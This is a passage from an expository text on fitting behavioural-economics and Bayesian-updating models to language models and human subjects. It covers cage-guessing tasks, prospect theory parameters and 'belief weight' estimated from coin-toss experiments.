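A researcher can also simulate choices from the fitted parameters and compare them with the real ones on particular kinds of trial, not just in total. In El-Gamal and Grether's cutoff model, the best fit to the Californian students has them guessing on 38% of trials, so it predicts that they will choose the wrong cage 19% of the time even when the evidence is overwhelming. The version of the structural model with calculation errors but no decision noise predicts almost no mistakes on such trials, but the students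 did make some. The structural logit model, in which the error rate falls to about 7% for an agent that is certain, matches their choices much better than either.

For GPT-3.5, the same comparison reveals a problem. The students' errors were spread over nearly all kinds of trial, but GPT-3.5 was almost always right on some kinds and often wrong on others. For example, it often named the second cage when the first had a prior of 0.6 and four of the six balls were marked, which should have made the choice fairly easy. Mu and colleagues found that their model fitted GPT-3.5's choices well overall, with two exceptions. GPT-3.5 named the first cage more often than the model predicted after two marked balls at a prior of 0.3, when the evidence was against that cage, and less often than predicted after five marked balls at a prior of 0.6, when the evidence favored it.

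### Rival models

Mu and colleagues' comparison of models for the Californian students included a five-parameter neural network that does not assume an agent with a belief of exactly 1/2 is equally likely to name either cage. It improved the fit so little that they could not reject the assumption (p = 0.115). Larger networks, which had to learn how to combine the prior with the number of marked balls, did not predict the students' choices much better either.

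A flexible network is a useful comparison because it can pick up regularities that the equations leave out, but only if its inputs contain them. These networks received the number of marked balls but not their order, so they would not have detected a subject who looks only at the last ball. The result also comes from students. Even if a network can barely improve on the equations for people, it may improve on them a lot for a language model.

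Two rivals can also fit about equally well, as the two models of impatience did for the Hungarian job-seekers. People tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Prospect theory describes this with a curve that turns the true probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010) estimated γ at about 0.69 for people in Vietnam, which turns probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% into weights of 17%, 45% and 77%. Ferdinand Vieider's *Decisions Under Uncertainty as Bayesian Inference on Choice Options* (2024) derives a similar pattern from Bayes' rule. In his account, the mind registers a stated probability imprecisely and combines it with what it expected beforehand. Suppose an agent does this by averaging log odds, with the stated probability counting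 for 64% of the average and a prior expectation of 37% counting for the rest. Its adjusted probabilities are also 17%, 45% and 77%, and the two curves differ by at most half a percentage point for stated probabilities between 1% and 99%.

No realistic set of gambles could separate these curves, even though the agent distorts probabilities in one model and reasons well from imperfect perception in the other. A researcher can tell the two models apart by making the probabilities harder to read. The Bayesian agent should then rely more on its prior, which flattens the curve, while prospect theory gives no reason to expect γ to change.

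### Predicting a second design

Fitting a model to one set of conditions and predicting behavior in another is a harder test. This was possible with the 79 Wisconsin students, who faced both the six-ball Californian design and a seven-ball one. In the seven-ball design, 40% of the balls were marked in the first cage and 60% in the second, so a marked ball was now evidence against the first cage. Mu and colleagues estimated the parameters from the six-ball choices and used them to predict the seven-ball choices.

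The predictions for the students were fairly accurate. Some of this accuracy was to be expected, since the likelihood ratio changes direction automatically and any subject who understood the new cages would have changed direction too. The predictions for GPT-3.5 were poor, even though the model had fit its six-ball choices well. With ordinary positive coefficients, a higher prior or stronger evidence for a cage can only make an agent more likely to name it. GPT-3.5's choices lacked this property, called monotonicity, for both the prior and the evidence, so no parameter values with a sensible meaning can describe them. Mu and colleagues considered adding terms that would allow for reversals, but they had too few observations to avoid overfitting.

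GPT-3.5's fitted coefficients are therefore unreliable measurements. The conclusion that GPT-3.5 usually ignored the starting odds is safer, because its written answers show the same thing.

### Stability across tasks and wordings

A model can predict well in a new setting even if its parameters have changed. To test structural stability, the researcher fits one set of parameters to both settings, then a separate set to each, and checks whether the separate fits raise the likelihood more than chance would. Mu and colleagues rejected stability for the Wisconsin students (p = 0.002). The share of students with efficient decision rules rose from 32% in the six-ball design to 77% in the seven-ball design, but the remaining students were so noisy that average efficiency fell slightly, from 96.5% to 95.5%.

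Mu and colleagues found the same pattern in Holt and Smith's experiment, where subjects stated probabilities. Parameters fitted to trials with one or two draws predicted the median answers on trials with three or four draws well. But when they fitted the trials with three or four draws separately, the share of subjects with nearly ideal coefficients was 55% instead of 27%, and the calculation error of this type was 0.74 instead of 1.22. They concluded that the model only approximates more complicated thinking.

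The test also rejected stability for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though less strongly for GPT-4o. Mu and colleagues take the weaker rejection as a sign that the model describes later versions better. They may be right, but a change in the coefficients is also harder to detect as a system improves, because an agent that makes few errors provides little evidence about its coefficients in either design.

Parameter estimates can change even when the agent's method doesn't. For example, suppose an agent picks the ideal cage on 90% of trials, however strong the evidence, and we fit it with a model that assumes ideal beliefs and the usual decision noise. On trials like the running example, where the ideal belief is 0.41, the best estimate of the noise is 0.08. On easier trials, where the ideal belief is 0.10, it is 0.36. The estimate rises only because the model, at a fixed noise level, predicts fewer errors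 on easier trials, while the agent's error rate stays the same.

GPT-4's fitted coefficients changed order between tasks. In the six-ball task it gave the prior more weight than the draws, but in the stated-probability task both of its types gave the prior less. The tasks differ in the cages, the number of draws and the form of the answer, and any of these differences could have caused the change. The imbalance is therefore specific to the task, and someone who had run only one experiment and reported it as a general trait of GPT-4 would have got its direction wrong for the other task.

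Parameters fitted to people have the same problem. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30 and fitted learning models to each task. People who were noisier in one task tended to be noisier in the others, although the agreement was weaker than it could have been. Learning rates did not carry over between tasks, and some rose with age in one task but fell in another. A difference between a language model's learning rate and a person's therefore means little unless both come from the same task.

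The smallest change a researcher can make is to the wording. Mu and colleagues replaced the cages and balls with ponds and fish in 100 trials for each version of ChatGPT. Accuracy went from 63% to 69% for GPT-3.5, from 85% to 83% for GPT-4 and from 94% to 92% for GPT-4o, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But with so few trials, only a change of around ten points or more in GPT-4's accuracy would have been significant. The test also measured only accuracy, which can stay the same while the coefficients change.

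### Prospect theory fitted to language models

Researchers have tried prospect theory on language models more often than most other models of choice, so it is a good case for these checks. Besides decision noise, the theory has three main parameters: r, which controls how fast the value of money levels off; ℓ, loss aversion; and γ, from the weighting curve above. If an agent's goal is to win as much money as possible on average, the ideal value of all three is 1. Someone who values a second million less than the first can reasonably have an r below 1, so a departure from r = 1 is an error only relative to the stated goal. A γ other than 1 is harder to defend when the probabilities are exact.

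Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used 35 pairs of lotteries that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had designed for their work in Vietnam. They put each pair to seven language models 256 times. They told the two that can reason at length, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, not to calculate expected values. The average error in the table is the gap between the predicted and observed shares of choices, in percentage points:

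| Agent | r | ℓ | γ | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Vietnam | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 12 | 0.21 |
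| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 13 | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues call a fit reliable if the average error is at most 20 points and the pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B meet neither criterion. The 20-point limit is loose, since sampling alone would produce an average error of at most about 2.5 points with 256 repetitions. This form of prospect theory is therefore wrong in some respect for all seven models.

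Passing the thresholds also doesn't make the parameters believable. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest error in the table, but its ℓ is at the lower limit of the permitted range, and its γ implies that it treats an even chance as a 13% chance. Its low error and low pseudo-R² together suggest that its choices were often close to random, and many parameter settings can produce such choices. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that larger language models fit the theory better, but the 14-billion-parameter version did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one.

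The values of r look more consistent, between 0.4 and 0.6 for nearly all of the language models, and Wang and colleagues interpret them as moderate risk aversion. Their choice rule makes this doubtful because it has no parameter for decision noise. If an agent chooses a certain 20 over a certain 10 on 90% of trials, its choices don't show its attitude to risk, because neither option is risky. But the rule can explain the 10% of mistakes only by making the values of the two options closer, which requires an r of about 0.62 with payoffs in these units. Estimates from the other large study also point to this problem. When Ge and colleagues fixed decisiveness at 1 instead of estimating it, the estimates of r for four of their language models rose from just under 0.9 to between 277 and 391.

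### Why loss aversion scatters around 1

Human studies often estimate loss aversion at about 2, so researchers have looked for something similar in language models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Each model made 90 choices as each of 30 simulated participants. The estimates of loss aversion (ℓ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

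The main reason is that most of these systems followed expected value. Five of the nine (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano) accepted at least 94% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of those that were worth less. For an agent that follows expected value, a chance of losing £5 exactly cancels an equal chance of winning £5, so ℓ is 1.

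Small departures of ℓ from 1 may come from how an agent handles ties. When the gamble and the sure amount were worth the same, most of the language models tended to take the sure amount. An agent that always does this and otherwise follows expected value turns down an even chance of winning or losing £9, which requires an ℓ above 1, but accepts an even chance of winning £10 or losing £9, which requires an ℓ below 1.11. No two unequal amounts in the experiment had a ratio closer to 1, so with r = 1 any ℓ between 1 and 1.11 fits all of this agent's choices. The estimates for GPT-5-nano, between 1.005 and 1.04, are in this range and differ significantly from 1, but a habit of declining fair bets would explain them just as well as a slight dislike of losses would.

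Larger departures sometimes indicate that the theory doesn't apply. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble on 54% of trials where it was the worse option. Llama 4 Maverick took it on 32% of trials where it was better and 23% where it was worse, and none of the models Marks and Vollberg tried fitted its choices well. They sensibly interpret ℓ only where an agent's choices vary enough to determine it. The wide spread in the previous table, from 0.01 to 4.00, probably reflects poor fits more than real differences in how these systems treat losses. Two of the values are at the lower limit, and one is exactly 4.000, which may be an upper limit.

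Marks and Vollberg also had the language models rate how good or bad each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each outcome came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion, and even tiny amounts received strong ratings. When they reran this part with GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 and put all the outcomes in one prompt, the exponent of the rating curve, which plays the same role as r, rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 to between 0.87 and 0.98, making the curve nearly straight. The combined prompt also changed the format of the answer. But when the language models gave one rating at a time with their earlier ratings in view, the exponents still rose part of the way, to between 0.34 and 0.56. The curve seems to depend on what else is in the prompt, so neither language model has a single value of r for feelings.

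### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge and colleagues found two clusters among the 20 language models they tested, one of reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers gave each model three pairs of gambles and varied whether they presented them as gains or losses, the order of the gambles, whether they asked for an explanation, and whether they stated the probabilities or instead listed 20 or 100 past payoffs.

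Among the leading commercial systems, the reasoning models' choice rates correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models. It was 0.14 for the 360 people, partly because the gambles chosen were ones on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. The order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Comparisons between versions of the same open language models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the two kinds of model.

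Prospect theory fits the reasoning models much better than it fits the conversational models or people. With stated probabilities, the correlation between predicted and actual choice rates was 0.96 or higher for the three leading reasoning models, 0.55 to 0.87 for the conversational models and 0.79 for people. With lists of past payoffs, the correlation was still 0.94 or higher for the reasoning models but fell to between 0.45 and 0.58 for the conversational models and to 0.53 for people. Fitted parameters therefore mean less for conversational models and people. But the contrast between reasoning and conversational models also appears in the raw choices and the effects of order, so it doesn't depend on prospect theory.

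A model can fit an agent's choices very well without determining r and γ. For GPT-5.1, with stated probabilities, Ge and colleagues report an r of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, but the 95% intervals are 1.28 to 1.35 for r and 1.14 to 1.22 for γ, so neither contains its estimate. This can happen because an agent with r = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, an agent with r = 1.33 and γ = 1.16, and an ideal agent with both at 1 all prefer the same option in each of the three pairs of gambles. GPT-5.1's nearly perfect fit is therefore compatible with mild risk aversion, no risk aversion, or risk seeking.

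The human estimates depend on which version of the theory is fitted. With separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses, r was 0.87 for stated probabilities. In the standard version, which has a loss-aversion parameter and a single decisiveness parameter, r was 0.04, indicating extreme risk aversion. The mean squared error was 0.004 for both versions. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference in r to the standard version's difficulty separating loss aversion from decisiveness. This is plausible because none of their gambles mixes gains with losses.

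They also treat all 360 people as one agent. The fitted human decisiveness for losses was 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, and they conclude that people choose almost at random when facing losses. But the pooled choices would look just as random if half of the people firmly preferred one option and half the other. As with the Californian students, the average may not describe any individual.

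Ge and colleagues also tested a rival model, based on how much an agent would regret each choice. It fitted much worse than prospect theory, with negative correlations for people and GPT-4.1 when probabilities were stated. This rules out one rival, but beating a model that fits so badly is weak support for prospect theory. Ge and colleagues describe their parameters as a summary of behavior and advise against reading them as precise estimates.

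### Words in place of numbers

Wang and colleagues tested stability by replacing numerical probabilities with phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful". To measure what each phrase meant to each language model, they had the language model choose between a known chance of winning a prize and a chance described only by the phrase. The phrase's numerical equivalent was the known chance at which the language model picked each option half the time. They then rewrote the lotteries using the phrases closest to the original probabilities, adjusting the equivalents so that each pair added up to 100%, and fitted the parameters again.

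For most of the language models, r changed little, but ℓ and γ changed considerably. The larger Qwen models were steadier than the smaller systems, though not fully stable. The average error of the fit also changed, rising for Qwen2.5-7B and falling for Qwen2.5-14B. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fitted parameter is not automatically a stable measure of a language model's attitude to risk. They had no human group for this part, so people's parameters might shift in the same way.

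According to the Bayesian explanation of the weighting curve, an agent combines stated probabilities with a prior. It should rely more on the prior when the statements are vague, which would lower γ. In most of these language models, γ rose instead. This is evidence against the Bayesian explanation for them, but it is weak because the theory fitted several of them badly to begin with.

### A wrong model as a projection

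Every model in this field is wrong to some degree, so researchers need a way to decide when one is still useful. Zhang and colleagues defend their model of exploration by treating the fit as a projection, meaning that the parameters identify the member of the model family whose behavior is closest to the agent's, whether or not the agent works that way. With enough data, maximum likelihood finds this closest member, where distance is the average difference between the logarithms of the true and predicted probabilities of the agent's choices. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the model to standard bandit algorithms, whose rules are known exactly, to learn what the parameters mean for agents outside the family.

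Fitting the shared model to choices made by a known algorithm is a good way to calibrate it. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, draws a random guess at each option's average reward from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. Suppose its best estimates for two options differ by 5 points. Early on, when the difference between its guesses has a standard deviation of 10 points, it picks the better option 69% of the time. Later, when the standard deviation is 2, it does so 99% of the time. A softmax rule would need an inverse temperature of about 0.16 to match the first figure and about 1.0 to match the second. A model with one fixed inverse temperature will return a value in between, which depends on how long the experiment lasts. A researcher who has seen this happen with a known algorithm will be more careful about interpreting a low inverse temperature in a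 language model.

The example also shows the limits of the defense. A projection is the closest member of the family for a given agent and set of trials, so it summarizes behavior under the tested conditions and may not hold under others. Two agents that follow different rules can also have the same projection, such as the subject who looks at the last ball and a truly erratic one.

A projection is riskier still when the aim is to infer what an agent wants. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2023) derives mathematically which errors in an assumed model of behavior lead to wrong conclusions about an agent's rewards. Some errors are harmless. An observer who assumes softmax choice and only needs to know which actions are best can still identify them if the agent takes those actions most often. But in the standard models, assuming the wrong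 discount factor, which sets how quickly future rewards lose value, can lead to wrong conclusions.

Suppose an agent multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for each step it has to wait, and is indifferent between 10 points now and some prize in 100 steps. The prize must be worth about 27 points to the agent, but an observer who assumes a factor of 0.98 will infer a value of about 75. The observer's model fits this choice perfectly, even though an error of only 0.01 in the factor nearly triples the inferred value. The observer could discover the mistake by offering the same prize after a different delay, because the inferred value would change.

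## Measuring how much evidence stands behind a belief

In the cage task, the experimenter states the starting odds, so the fitted coefficients describe how an agent uses a belief it was given. In a longer task, the agent builds its belief from what it has seen, and two agents can hold the same belief based on very different amounts of evidence.

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads, and every value is equally likely at the start. After k heads in n tosses, an ideal reasoner predicts heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after twenty heads in forty. If the next sixteen tosses in each case include twelve heads, the first prediction rises to 14/20 = 0.70 and the second to 33/58 ≈ 0.57. Nobody could have foreseen this difference from the original predictions alone, because both were 0.5.

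*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a belief currently predicts from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief counts for.

### Deriving belief weight

To measure belief weight, the researcher sets up many beliefs with different proportions of heads behind them, adds m new tosses with various proportions of heads, and asks for a prediction each time. A linear regression then gives two slopes:

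later prediction = c + u × old proportion + v × new proportion

Here u is what remains of the old belief and v is the effect of the new tosses. The belief weight is

w = m × u / v

For an ideal reasoner whose prior is worth w₀ tosses (two for the prior above), the later prediction is the total number of heads, including the imaginary ones in the prior, divided by w₀ + n + m. The slopes are therefore

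u = n / (w₀ + n + m) and v = m / (w₀ + n + m)

The denominators cancel, so w = n. For example, with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, u is 64/82, v is 16/82, and w is 64.

If an agent reasons perfectly but moves every answer halfway toward 0.5, both slopes are halved and w is still 64. The ratio of coefficients had the same advantage in the cage task, where the data often determined the ratio but not the scale. This advantage depends on the agent compressing old and new evidence equally. w also becomes very large when v is close to zero, so Li and colleagues classify a belief as "not revised" if the confidence interval for v includes zero or w is above 1,000.

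### Six ways to set a belief

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight language models, whose developers publish the trained networks, with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They set the models' beliefs about a coin in six ways:

| Method | What the language model gets | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 8 to 64 outcomes, written out in order | Number of outcomes |
| Summary | The counts of heads and tails | Number of outcomes |
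| Told rate | A probability from a source with a stated accuracy | Depends on the source |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain probability | Unlimited |
| Steering | A pattern added to the network's internal activity, which imitates a different record | Same as the record |
| Transplant | Internal activity copied from the end of a long record into a short one | Same as the long record |

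They usually followed this with sixteen new outcomes, 25% or 75% of them heads. They then asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss is heads. For the six models they ran themselves, they also measured the probability that the model would continue the sequence with heads. An ideal reasoner's answers would imply the same probability of heads on all three measures.

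The language models often did not follow the evidence as closely as an ideal reasoner, whose prediction follows the proportion of heads in a record of 64 flips with a slope of 0.97. When asked for an expected count, the three smallest models had slopes of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the slope of 0.02, followed the same record with a slope of 0.74 when it continued the sequence instead. In continuing the sequence, it almost completely ignored a rate it had been told (a slope of 0.01), although it repeated that rate nearly perfectly when asked for an expected count.

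Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that a language model's stated confidence is not interchangeable with the confidence in its token probabilities. A belief weight therefore applies only to one way of asking the model, and a researcher who reports it has to state the question used.

### Equal answers, different updates

The simplest test in the study needs no regression. Li and colleagues took records and summaries of 64 tosses for which a language model gave nearly the same answer to the next-toss question, within 0.02. They added the same sixteen outcomes to both. The table shows how much higher the answer was after sixteen outcomes with 75% heads than after sixteen with 25%:

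| Agent | After a record | After a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Only Qwen3-32B treated the two forms alike. Four models moved away from the summary more easily than from the record, and Qwen3.8-27B did the opposite.

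These differences can come from compression as well as from belief weight. The weights for 64 tosses, which correct for compression, are as follows:

| Language model | Expected count: record | Expected count: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
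| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

(Gemma-3-27B too rarely answered the expected-count question with a number.)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the next-toss weights are practically equal, at 21 and 22. Its answers moved further after a summary than after a record in the matched test because they follow a summary much more closely, so all its answers after a record are compressed. For the other models that moved unequally, the weights differ in the same direction as the matched test, so compression alone doesn't explain their results.

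Overall, the models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when shown a record and 9 to 151 when shown a summary. Larger models were no more accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. On the next-toss question, the largest models weighed records and summaries about equally, but they gave the 64 tosses the weight of only 21 to 32.

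Some of these weights, like the coefficients of the pooled students, are averages over quite different answers. After a summary and sixteen new outcomes, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion in 74% of its answers to the expected-count question. Many of its other answers used the new outcomes, so its weight of 100 may not describe any single answer.

### Wording, layout and steering

In the three smallest models, the weight of a summary hardly depended on the number of tosses it stated. Raising that number from 8 to 64 should have multiplied the weight by eight, but it multiplied it by between 0.7 and 3.5, depending on the model and the question. In Qwen3.8-27B, the weight rose too much, by a factor of fifteen under the expected-count question.

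Layout also affected how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's continuation responded to new outcomes. When sixteen new outcomes followed a record of 64 on a separate line, the slope of the response was 0.36, well above the ideal 0.20. The slope was zero when the same outcomes continued the record's line.

The question made the most difference for a told rate. Qwen3-8B treated a told rate as worth 288 tosses under the expected-count question and 10 under the next-toss question. The ideal value depends on how far the agent should trust the source. For example, if a source that is right 95% of the time, and otherwise uninformative, reports a 0.75 probability of heads, and only four of the next sixteen tosses are heads, an ideal reasoner gives the source about a 1% chance of being right and predicts heads with probability 0.28. Treating the report as a fixed number of observations can't represent this, because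 the ideal reasoner drops the report almost entirely.

Steering can produce a belief that gives the right prediction but is easily undone by new evidence, though this depends on the model. Li and colleagues added a pattern to the network's activity at the end of a record of sixteen tosses, which shifted the prediction about as much as a different record would have. After sixteen new outcomes, at most 12% of that shift was left in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for real records and 53% for an ideal reasoner. The shift remained after a passage of the same length about a town library, so the new evidence removed it, not the extra text. Qwen3.8-27B kept 34% to 61% of the steered shift, more than the 29% it kept of the shift from a real record.

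### Written counts

Li and colleagues suggest that these models re-read the text for each answer rather than keep a running count of their evidence. The belief weight would then be whatever the re-reading recovers. When they hid the first 48 of 64 outcomes from everything after the record, Llama-3.1-8B's response to the record fell to 34% of its former size and its belief weight to 29%. Re-reading would produce these drops, but they acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out a separate store of belief weight. Transplanting activity from a long record into a short one also failed to transfer the weight.

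When Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B answered the next-toss question directly, 64 tosses were worth 17 to 30 as a record and 16 to 107 as a summary. When the models reasoned in writing first, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. In their reasoning, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total.

The answers followed these written counts even when the counts were wrong. Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads where there were 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched its written count in 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount should have changed the answer. So the average weight can be near 64 even when some answers are wrong. After a record of 64 and sixteen new outcomes, 64% to 79% of the reasoned answers matched the true total, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary.

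The study also covers three proprietary systems, which researchers can observe only through their replies. This required a slightly different prompt, and since prompts affect belief weight, the fair comparison is with open models given the same one:

| Language model | Expected count: record | Expected count: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 57 | 30 | 23 |
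| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 103 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to ideal, and GPT-6 Sol was close for records but undervalued summaries. So the finding that scale didn't help applies to the nine open-weight models, not to language models in general. It is less clear why these three systems did better. Claude Opus 5.5 always has some reasoning switched on and used it on 98% of the prompts, so it may simply have counted. The other two had reasoning switched off, though Gemini 4 Argon still used some on 5% of prompts. Li and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from the replies whether the weight arises in the answer itself or in computation before it.

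They name other limits too. The task is a single coin with two outcomes. Only some of the models had a continuation they could interpret, and the one model that kept steered beliefs differs from the others in architecture and generation. They fixed seven predictions before testing the three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Of the 21 resulting tests, eight succeeded, six failed and seven could not be evaluated. Predictions that the question and the form of the evidence would affect belief weight mostly held, while those about the exact pattern mostly failed. They tested no people, so the study compares language models with the ideal reasoner but not with humans.

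### Other fitted models of updating

Belief weight compares a whole body of old evidence with a whole body of new evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, instead fitted a rule for each toss. The agent keeps a tally of heads and one of tails. At each toss it multiplies both tallies by a discount δ, then adds 1 to the tally for the side that came up. Its prediction is the share of heads:

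prediction = heads tally / (heads tally + tails tally)

For a coin that never changes, the ideal δ is 1, because old tosses are as informative as new ones. The estimates for eight small open models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. At 0.91, a toss loses half its influence after about seven more tosses, and at 0.31, the latest toss determines 69% of the prediction.

The coin in this experiment had a 75% chance of landing heads for the first fifty tosses and a 25% chance for the next fifty, so an agent that suspected a change would have been right to discount earlier tosses. These numbers are therefore not clear evidence of a defect. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' departures from Bayes' rule to poor starting beliefs, which favored heads in every model, rather than to faulty updating.

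The discount also doesn't carry over to the other study. After a long record and sixteen new tosses, the rule implies a belief weight of

16 × δ¹⁶ / (1 − δ¹⁶)

which is about 4.6 for δ = 0.91 and almost zero for the 0.47 that they estimated for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues found a weight of 17 for the same model's continuations when the new tosses were on a separate line, and no response to new tosses on the same line. But when they wrote the tosses out as a sentence, as in the earlier experiment, with a change of rate halfway, Llama again relied mainly on the later tosses. The discount seems to describe how the model handles one kind of text, so it lacks structural stability.

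*BayesBench* (2026) gave language models 100 coin tosses one at a time. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions often went too far toward 0 or 1. Short memory may also explain these extreme predictions, since an agent with δ = 0.31 would predict heads with at least 97% probability after any three heads in a row. An agent that remembered every toss but exaggerated the proportion of heads could make similar predictions, so predictions alone don't always distinguish the two.

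Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied how fast evidence adds up. They filled prompts with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of some character, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the language model was to answer the next question in character. Leaving out the term for steering, their model is

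log odds = starting log odds + g × N^(1 − α)

where N is the number of examples and g the strength of the evidence. If α is 0, each example adds the same amount, which is ideal when there are only two possibilities and each example favors one of them equally. With α = 0.5, going from 16 to 64 examples only doubles the accumulated evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assumed growth that can be less than proportional, following earlier work, and fitted α along with the other parameters. They report how well the whole curve predicts and give no value for α itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for conditions left out of the fitting correlated with the real probabilities at 0.98.

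An α above 0 can be correct. With the coin of unknown bias, an ideal reasoner who has seen N heads and no tails has odds of N + 1 to 1 for another head, so its log odds grow with the logarithm of N, much more slowly than in proportion to N. If a language model considers characters who are narcissistic most of the time, as well as those who always or never are, its log odds should also grow more slowly than in proportion to the evidence. The ideal value of α depends on which possibilities the agent ought to consider, and this task doesn't specify them.

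Questions with two fixed answers are simpler, because an ideal reasoner needs only its current probability to take account of new evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city and calculated its confidence from its token probabilities. They then gave it advice from a second, fictitious language model with a stated accuracy. They divided the actual change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule requires, so the ideal ratio is 1. When Gemma could not see its first answer, the ratio was 1.10 for advice that agreed with that answer and 2.58 for advice that disagreed.

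For example, suppose the model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Confidence should fall to 56%, which still favors the original answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take confidence to 27% and reverse the choice. A single evidence coefficient, as in the cage model, would hide this asymmetry by averaging over it.

Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect. With no advice at all, this raised the model's confidence to 21 percentage points above the ideal on average. The tendency to stick with the visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another language model. When the model saw its own answer and then received opposing advice, the two errors partly canceled and left it only about 9 points overconfident. Judged by that condition alone, it would have seemed to update fairly well. (How agents weigh two sources against each other,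 such as an image and a text, is the subject of the next section.)

### Summaries that replace a record

Systems that work on long tasks often save space by replacing the record of what has happened with a shorter summary. The matched-answer test shows why asking the same question before and after the replacement isn't enough to check the summary.

Suppose a system has seen 64 tosses with 48 heads, and the next 16 include only four heads. Ignoring the small effect of the prior, it should predict a 0.65 probability of heads. If the summary of the first 64 counts as 9 tosses, as for Qwen3.5-397B under the expected-count question, the prediction falls to 0.43 and the system expects tails. If it counts as 151, as for Qwen3.8-27B, the prediction falls only to 0.70. Li and colleagues note that no fixed correction can fix the error because it can go in either direction. A better check is to add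 the same new evidence to the record and to the summary and compare the answers.

They recommend that a summary preserve how much evidence stands behind a belief as well as what the belief predicts. They warn that stating the number of observations does this only if the model uses that number in its calculations. With reasoning switched on, a summary with counts may be better than the record of observations itself. The models used less than half as many tokens on the summary, and they answered correctly more often because they couldn't miscount the observations.

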